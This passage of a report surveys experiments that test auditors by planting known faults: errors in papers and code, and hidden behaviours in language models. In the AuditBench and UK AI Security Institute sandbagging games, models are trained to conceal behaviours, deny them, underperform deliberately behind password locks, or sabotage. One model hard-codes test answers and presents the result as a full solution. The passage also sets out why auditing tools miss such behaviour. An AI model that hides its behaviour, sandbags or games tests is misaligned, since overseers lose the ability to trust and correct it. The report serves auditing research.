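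ARC has beaten random testing on much larger networks, including on rare events, where testing is weakest. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that were sometimes within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times too rare for random testing to measure with a similar amount of computation. However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. The method relies on that randomness, and ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks.

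Work on real language models has produced narrower guarantees. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) extracted simplified versions of a language model's blocks and issued computer-checkable certificates of how far each version might stray from the original. The largest model had about three billion weights. But the method starts from a chosen set of prompts, so anyone relying on a certificate still has to ask whether those prompts resemble real use.

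In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked the stand-in networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers often use to explain a model. In one example, slightly rewording a request without changing its meaning switched the main features from ones about growing a pathogen culture to ones about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would have blocked the original and allowed the reworded version. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Ladner and Althoff could prove limits on the gap between stand-in and model one layer at a time, but their method does not yet scale to a whole model. In the later layers, the gap was arguably too wide for the explanations to mean anything.

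In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director writes that nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's mechanism how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems. The only way to find out is to run the model and count how often it succeeds. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

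## Experiments that planted errors in papers and code

The calculations about adding reviewers assumed that each one had a 20% chance of finding a given flaw. Ordinary review can't measure this chance, because nobody knows how many flaws the work contained. To measure it, researchers add known errors to a finished piece of work, send it to reviewers and count how many of those errors the reviewers report.

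Kaur complained that hardly any AI laboratories have tested their red-teaming on models with a known fault. Medical journals were running this kind of test on their own reviewers by the late 1990s.

### Medical reviewers

In 1998, Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned reports. The average report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses.

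Godlee et al. mainly wanted to test two reforms, hiding the authors' names from reviewers and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. Reviewers caught an average of 1.7 to 2.1 planted errors, depending on the rules they worked under.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, though individuals varied considerably. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a trial with nine planted errors and reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one.

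Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. A drug trial should assign patients to treatments by chance. If healthier patients tend to get the new drug, it will look better than it is, which is a reason to doubt the whole result. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed this error. Among those who did not recommend rejection, the figure was below 40% for every paper.

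The BMJ trial also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), some reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-study package, and a control group got neither. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes open peer review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group, but six months later the advantage was no longer apparent. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, though the estimate was imprecise. The BMJ's reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper, whether or not they had been trained.

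A paper's conclusion seems to affect how closely reviewers check it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each judged one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment had made no difference, and gave the identical method higher marks in the version where it had worked. An auditor who expects a model to be safe could easily overlook problems in the same way.

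### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its reviewing by giving about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The experiments show how much a decision depends on which committee makes it. The organisers planted no errors and nobody knew which decisions were right, so the results can't show how many flaws the committees missed.

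*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examines the 2014 data, in which the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 (23%). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35% of papers.

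The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but most of their agreement was about papers that both rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%, so its decision on those papers was close to a coin toss. An acceptance is still real evidence, because the other committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the first rejected, less than a third of the rate for papers that the first accepted.

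Much of this is taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *f* is the quality that all reviewers would see in the paper, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε* is the reviewer's private opinion of this paper. Once they had removed *b*, about half of the remaining variation came from private opinion. Two people who disagree about whether an idea is exciting haven't overlooked anything. Likewise, when Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members about the split decisions of 2021, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way.

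But some disagreements were over facts, where one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw of method and the other had not. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered the papers fatally flawed. If only the accepting committee had reviewed them, those papers would have appeared at the conference.

The results for ethics are worse. Reviewers could flag papers for a separate ethical review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is slightly more than the overlap expected by chance, which is fewer than one paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers being unsure what they should flag. Outsiders who agree to look for anything "concerning" in an AI model, without a more specific claim to check, would be similarly unsure.

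Agreement among reviewers does not make them trustworthy. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting the references, so their decisions would be perfectly consistent but worthless.

### Reviewers of code

Researchers have tested software reviewers in a similar way. In 2013 one team hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. One type was SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to the database through something like a search box. None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and those with more experience did not reliably do better.

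Journals have also had trouble predicting who will review well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with the ratings that editors gave to 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the qualifications one would look for on a CV, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict the ratings. A regulator may therefore have to test auditors on known flaws rather than rely on their credentials.

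Instructions made a much larger difference. In an online experiment with 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection.

Another experiment, with 146 participants, used a flaw that made a program accept input it should reject. Reviewers found the flaw much more easily when they could see how an attacker would exploit it. When they could not see a familiar attack, many missed the flaw even when prompted. This is discouraging for anyone looking for hidden behaviour in a language model, because outsiders often have to imagine both the fault and how it could be used.

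### AI reviewers

Language models now review papers too, and researchers have tested them in the same way, using far more errors than a human panel would agree to check. *FLAWS* (2025) is a benchmark of 713 planted errors, each of which undermines a paper's main claims. The best model, GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses for each.

Detection rates in 2026 studies are higher. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) altered 74 papers from eight fields, from genomics to high-energy physics. Litvak reports that the best set-up in that study recovered 71.6% of the errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted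 357 errors in recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and graded each as subtle, clear or blatant.

| Trial | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee et al. | 221 medical reviewers | 8 in one paper | 25% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 medical reviewers | 9 major errors in each of three papers | 29% to 33% on average |
| *FLAWS* | Language models | 713 | 39% for the best model |
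| Litvak | 11 AI systems | 100 in ten papers | 30% to 71%, depending on the system |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 12 AI systems | 357 in 30 papers | 1% to 81%, depending on the system and field |

The best AI systems found more than twice the share of planted errors that the medical reviewers did, but the papers and errors were different, so the results in the table are not directly comparable. AI systems also write much more. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 66 of the errors. An editor who received 70 comments on a paper would have to work out which ones mattered, and Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

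Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false complaints by also running the systems on copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems combined, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

How the systems worked mattered as much as which tools they had. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when simply asked for a referee's report and 61.0% when given long, detailed instructions. Under the short instruction it wrote no scripts to check the numbers, and even under the long one it never fetched a cited paper to see whether the citation was accurate. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to fetch the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the false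 citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning this requirement gave no such lead, probably because the models had already learned that literature.

Some systems catch errors that others miss, and Litvak's eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. But all eleven missed the other seven, which suggests that they tend to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any particular one would have been below 1 in 5,000.

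All seven errors were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without it, a reader should wonder whether they ran many analyses and published the one that worked, but no system raised this question. An AI company's evaluation report that leaves out a bad run is just as hard to fault, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

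AI reviewers also repeat each other's points more often than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. A journal that replaced its human reviewers with several AI ones might therefore get more accurate reviews that cover a somewhat narrower range of points.

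It is easier to measure whether people like AI reviews than whether the reviews catch errors. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed authors and reviewers after AAAI, another large AI conference, had supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. In 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But authors can't mark a review down for missing an error that everybody overlooked.

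### How far the rates carry over

Whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. The models caught nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, many of them deletions. The 71% figure therefore depends on both GPT-5.5's ability and how hard Litvak chose to make the test.

Some planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed a number in a paper's abstract so that it conflicted with the results, or reversed a conclusion and left the rest of the text alone. A careful reader can notice the contradiction. Natural errors are less likely to leave one, because an honest mistake early in an analysis usually carries through to the end, and someone who invents data will try to make the figures match. Other planted errors may be harder to catch than natural ones,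 such as a single missing sentence in an otherwise careful paper. Litvak considers this difference in difficulty the most important limitation, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Comparisons within a trial are more reliable than the detection rates themselves. If the same reviewers catch many more of the same errors after a change of instructions, the instructions probably mattered, even if the errors were artificial.

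People in a trial may also try harder if they know that someone is checking. Godlee et al. allowed for this by not telling one of their five groups about the study, and found no significant difference between the groups. However, nearly half of the reviewers they approached never sent a report, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

Reviewers can also notice more than they write down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, unknowingly reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for a BMJ experiment. She told the editors that it was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but they never asked her to. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same. If so, the low counts of reported errors are partly due to busy reviewers stopping once they had reached a verdict.

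Reviewers who recommend rejection can reasonably stop looking for errors after finding one fatal flaw, since that is enough to reject a paper. An auditor who advises against releasing a model could stop early for the same reason. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors in the larger BMJ trial than those who did.

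## Experiments that planted hidden behaviours in language models

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour, then give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is and see whether they find it. The organisers decide what the investigators may use, so they can compare testing models from the outside with examining their internals, using the same models for both.

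Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made this comparison on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

### The AuditBench models

All of the main models started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws.

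Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that at this stage the document-trained models confessed to their planted behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. A model that was really concealing something would confess less often, so the researchers also trained the models not to confess. They used a weaker and a stronger form of this training, and the stronger form reduced the confession rate to 1% or 2%. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of training against confession.

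The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, or pieces of words, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times in every set-up, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. Human investigators couldn't have repeated the investigations this way, because they couldn't start afresh on a model once they had learned its hidden behaviour.

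### Which tools found the behaviours

The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using chat alone. It did best on behaviours like flattery that appear in ordinary answers.

Three black-box techniques get a model to produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text. In user sampling, it writes what the user would say next. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it. These techniques made no difference when the agent had to use them by itself, and it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs. They became the best tools in the study when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results.

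| Tool added to chat | What the agent gets | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The model's continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | Many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Many answers whose opening words another model chose | 51.6% |
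| Petri, an automated auditor | Summaries and transcripts of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers the model gave while a direction for honesty was added to its activations | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was one of five interpretability tools. A second kind of steering pushed the model towards answers in which it might confess. A sparse autoencoder listed the features active while the model read 50 general prompts. The logit lens translated activations from a middle layer into the words the model was closest to predicting at that point. The fifth tool was activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

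None of the five matched the three best black-box tools. They helped most on the easiest group, the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, where the agent's average success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, they changed the result by less than a point. With the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

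Looking inside one of the models opposed to AI regulation helped the agent find that bias, but two of the black-box tools helped more. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 run out of 16. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the list included features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and the two black-box tools, text completion and prefilling with generated prompts, raised it to 15.

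User sampling helped the agent investigate the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but no interpretability tool did. In user sampling, the model writes the user's side of a conversation. This model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

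The 58.0% for text completion averages very different results for the two ways of planting. The tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training and 82.6% on those with the stronger, which implies an average of about 31% for the conversation-trained models. The difference is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when it continues raw text. Hidden behaviours outside these experiments may not come from training on such documents.

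The hardest models to audit were the conversation-trained ones with the stronger training, where the average across set-ups was 22.2%. The agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and the best tool added only 2.1 points. So for this agent, outside testing beat interpretability overall, but neither was much use on the hardest models.

Outsiders can use the best black-box tools only if the company gives them more than a chat window, by letting them send the model raw text or write the start of its answers.

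### Why evidence did not always lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one of these tests, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the tool's output pointed towards it. Several tools that did well here didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The same techniques did much better when the prompts were generated automatically, probably because the agent no longer had to write them.

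Other tools distracted the agents. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit serious sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involved. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri did help with behaviours that take several turns to appear. Agents that had it caught the model that defers to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. But they caught the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without it. Honesty steering was more misleading, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

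The third problem was that the agents failed to come up with the right idea. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it wrote code that gave the expected answers to the test cases and presented this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder picked out a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. They made a similar mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

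When researchers find a suspicious feature in a model they already know is faulty, they have only weak evidence that an auditor would have found the fault, because clues are much easier to recognise when one already knows the answer.

Part of the gap may be due to the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it could narrow as agents improve. The choice of models for developing the tools may also have contributed. The researchers refined the tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training against confession, and the interpretability tools later did best on models with that training.

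### The UK sandbagging game

All 56 AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether a model had one. It could also make nine wrong guesses about a model and still succeed with the tenth, though that many false accusations would be unacceptable in a real audit.

Taylor and colleagues ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A team of three or four investigators received five models with their weights. Two were sandbagging with a password lock, and three were benign. The investigators had to work out which were which, and on which tests the sandbagging models were underperforming. For comparison, they had a weaker model known to be benign.

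In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. They accused all three benign models of sandbagging and cleared Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, as "the only model that should be deployed". They put the chance that each benign model was sandbagging above 90%. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for a winning accusation.

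The investigators relied mostly on two black-box methods. In the first, they and several AI tools read the models' answers for mistakes that looked deliberate. One tool flagged a benign model's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Another accused model was essentially the same as the team's comparison model, but the investigators had expected it to be more capable, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate.

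In the second method, the team tried different system prompts to see whether a model's scores jumped. Scores often jumped in benign models, and seemingly irrelevant prompts raised those models' scores as much as prompts meant to bring out hidden ability did. Cedar improved less than some of the benign models. The team did correctly suspect the other sandbagger, Oak, after one prompt raised its score on a set of hacking challenges by eight points.

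Probes would have led to somewhat better answers. The investigators had trained them on true and false statements that each model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on them. Harmless habits of phrasing set off the probes in two of the other models, and nobody found a clean way to correct for this. They also couldn't be sure that the probes were detecting deception rather than something that accompanied it in the training examples. One useful check was to tell each model to underperform and see whether its deception score rose. Oak's score didn't rise, so they rightly ignored its probe.

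In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and then reran the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it with 96% confidence. They also correctly cleared one benign model. But they now wrongly cleared Oak, and in total they classified two of the five models correctly.

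The investigators had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, the only test on which it was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training on one correct example therefore restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the investigators saw this in only one of them during the game.

The method is better at eliciting a model's abilities than at detecting whether the model was hiding them. One benign model gained ten points on a set of science questions, and so did the comparison model on some reasoning tasks. An investigator who sees a ten-point rise can't tell whether the model was hiding an ability or had never performed at its best. The size of the rise can also mislead, because giving Oak its password raised its score by only 13 points.

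To use this test, outsiders need the right to fine-tune the model, which black-box access doesn't include. They can use it without understanding the model, since nobody in the game had to explain how a lock worked to remove it, but they need a correct example of the right task. Training Cedar on one task usually restored its performance on others, but Oak had only one hidden ability, and training on other tasks didn't restore it. For open-ended work such as research, perhaps nobody can write a correct example.

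Afterwards Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. They found some suspicious features, including ones for programming errors and refusal. But in the original, unaltered Llama model, the most active feature during the tests was for refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing, so an auditor could easily have flagged it as sandbagging too.

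This evidence comes from one team and one set of five models, plus a trial round with five simpler ones. In the trial, black-box methods caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised moderate suspicion of the other, with no false accusations. Results therefore depend heavily on how much effort went into deceiving the investigators. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training may remove a password lock more easily than sandbagging that a model arrives at through reasoning. Such a model's written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging, though.

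### Finding a motive without the training data

Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game, this time with an AI auditor, that separates access to the weights from access to the training data. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor had to name the one motive behind all of them. Interpretability tools had helped auditors win this game before by making it easier to trace the habits to the training data. That approach may not work for a real fault, because the relevant data might be extremely rare, or there might be none in particular.

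A natural language autoencoder is meant to reveal the motive from the model's activations. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a written description. A second copy rebuilds the activations from that description alone, and the two are trained together to bring the rebuilt activations close to the originals. Without access to the training data, an auditor with this tool named the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

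That is a real improvement, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes include details that were not in the text the model was reading. Anyone can check for those errors, but a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means.

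Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using tasks that resemble parts of an audit. In one, the model had to identify the native language of an essay's writer. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay, so the descriptions revealed information that was in the activations but missing from the model's direct answers.

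Another task tested whether a judge could tell from the description alone why the model had made a mistake. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark and asked again to see whether it would have made the mistake anyway. Their changes to the method improved the results on most tasks, but not on this one. Longer training didn't help either, and on two other tasks it made the descriptions less useful, even though the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. The training rewards descriptions for how well activations can be rebuilt from them, which doesn't always make them useful to an auditor.

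### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program, Google's open-weight model Gemma misstated the range of numbers the program could produce. The model had been misled by the names of two parameters, "max" and "min". When an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

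The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and used them to test three interpretability tools: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A second agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the chance that the change would alter the model's behaviour. The agent's predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. This was true for both models they studied, and for agents built on models from three companies.

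The agent paid attention to the tools. Their output sometimes led it to the right answer, but about as often misled it or missed the point. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For changes that altered behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, which is a reason to be cautious about results from those games. But Karvonen and colleagues set a different task, in which the agent could already see the behaviour and had to predict what would change it. A tool could fail at this and still be good at finding hidden behaviours. The experiments also show that an outsider with black-box access can learn a lot about causes by changing one thing in the prompt and counting the results. The agents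 were not allowed to do this because it would have given them the answer.

### How closely planted behaviours resemble real ones

The main AuditBench results come from a single base model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, give reasons to doubt that AuditBench's ranking of tools would hold elsewhere. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They adjusted each method so that a given quirk appeared about equally often whichever method produced it.

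Even so, some versions were far easier to interpret than others. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk was introduced during the model's ordinary training rather than added at the end, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. The ranking of training methods by difficulty also changed between quirks and between base models. A tool's score in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the organisers planted the behaviour.

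The tools also worked best when they could compare the altered model with a reference model, such as the original. This comparison is natural in an experiment, but an auditor of a company's newest model often has no clean version to use.

These results suggest that auditing games make interpretability look more effective than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a bias that can work in the other direction. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can damage it in other ways. Some of the models they examined repeated themselves in ordinary conversation, and others could no longer give a reason for a decision. In one collection of 19 models, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool may therefore do worse on a model damaged by this training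 than it would on an intact one.

Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the projects that reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared. However, Sheshadri and colleagues describe some checks for unintended behaviour and for loss of the ability to follow instructions. Nobody has worked out how much either bias affects the AuditBench results, or which is larger.

The investigators also had reasons for suspicion that someone auditing a company's product may lack. The AuditBench agent had instructions to find a planted behaviour, and the UK team knew that colleagues were trying to fool them, which may partly explain why the team wrongly flagged so many models as having hidden behaviours.

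*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own auditing. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models. Together they identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

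## An experiment on trading model access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't see inside a model might make up for the missing access by sending the model more queries, or by analysing its answers with a larger model of their own. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far this works. If extra queries could replace access to the model's internals, a company worried about its trade secrets could let an auditor run more queries instead.

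Unlike the investigators in the auditing games, the auditor in this experiment always knows what to look for.

### How to measure an exchange rate

A small neural network, which Goyal and colleagues call a probe, does the auditing. It reads whatever the auditor can obtain, even if that is only the model's outputs, and estimates what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues vary three resources:

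- *Access* is how much of the audited model the probe can read. It starts with the output and adds the model's internal ("hidden") layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output.
- *Data* is the number of queries.
- *Computing power* is the size of the probe, counted in parameters, or weights.

For every combination of model access, data and computing power, the researchers train a probe on examples with known answers and score it on new ones. They then draw contours through the combinations with equal scores, as a map does for places of equal height. Suppose 1,000 queries without hidden layers score the same as 100 queries with one hidden layer. The exchange rate at that score is then ten times as many queries for one layer. If a contour runs parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource doesn't help.

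Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better probe or a different method might score higher.

### Fairness gaps

One of the three tasks is to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, deliberately making some fairer than others. They then trained probes of different sizes to estimate a classifier's fairness gap from 4 to 100 queries, and tested each probe on classifiers that were not in its training data. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except for the smaller probes. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

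Model access adds little to this task because the auditor can get the answer from the outputs, and the main difficulty is sampling error. If a classifier accepts half of each of two groups, an auditor who sends 50 queries from each group and subtracts the averages has a standard error of 0.1. Halving that error takes 400 queries in total. Cathy O'Neil's argument on mathbabe that auditors can work from outputs holds up well here.

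The benefit of computing power probably has more to do with the probe than with measuring fairness, which can be done by hand by subtracting two averages. The probe had to learn an equivalent calculation from an input of up to 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had only one or two neurons per layer.

### Catching a developer who reports a false response

In another task, the auditor sends a query and a dishonest developer reports the classifier's response to a different input. The developer picks an input that resembles the query but gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe must distinguish these false responses from honest ones.

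Goyal and colleagues score this task with AUROC. Suppose a detector gives three false responses suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false response with an honest one, and the false response has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rate honest responses as more suspicious than false ones.

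AUROC measures only the ranking, and an auditor also has to choose a cut-off score for raising the alarm. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a lie-detecting probe with an AUROC of 0.94 on one set of 139 lies. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests, the probe caught none of the lies.

In the false-response task, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 when it received only the reported prediction, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Yes and no are both plausible answers to most queries, so a probe without information about the classifier can't distinguish false answers from true ones. The classifier's raw score, before rounding to yes or no, added 0.08 to the AUROC on average. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one closest to the input 0.05, probably because that layer keeps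 details of the input that later layers have lost.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which did little better than chance. Adding queries improved results up to about 100 queries, especially when the probe had access to the hidden layers. Using a larger probe rarely helped.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the task, the developer simply swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite prediction. The classifier was usually unsure about such inputs, so an auditor could detect the swap nearly perfectly from its raw score alone. A developer who could also fake the hidden layers would be harder to catch, though an auditor with the weights could run the query and compare the answers without a probe.

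Both tasks used artificial data and classifiers with only five inputs. The results illustrate why access matters for one question and not the other, but they are a poor guide to how many queries an audit of a commercial system would need.

### Lies by four language models

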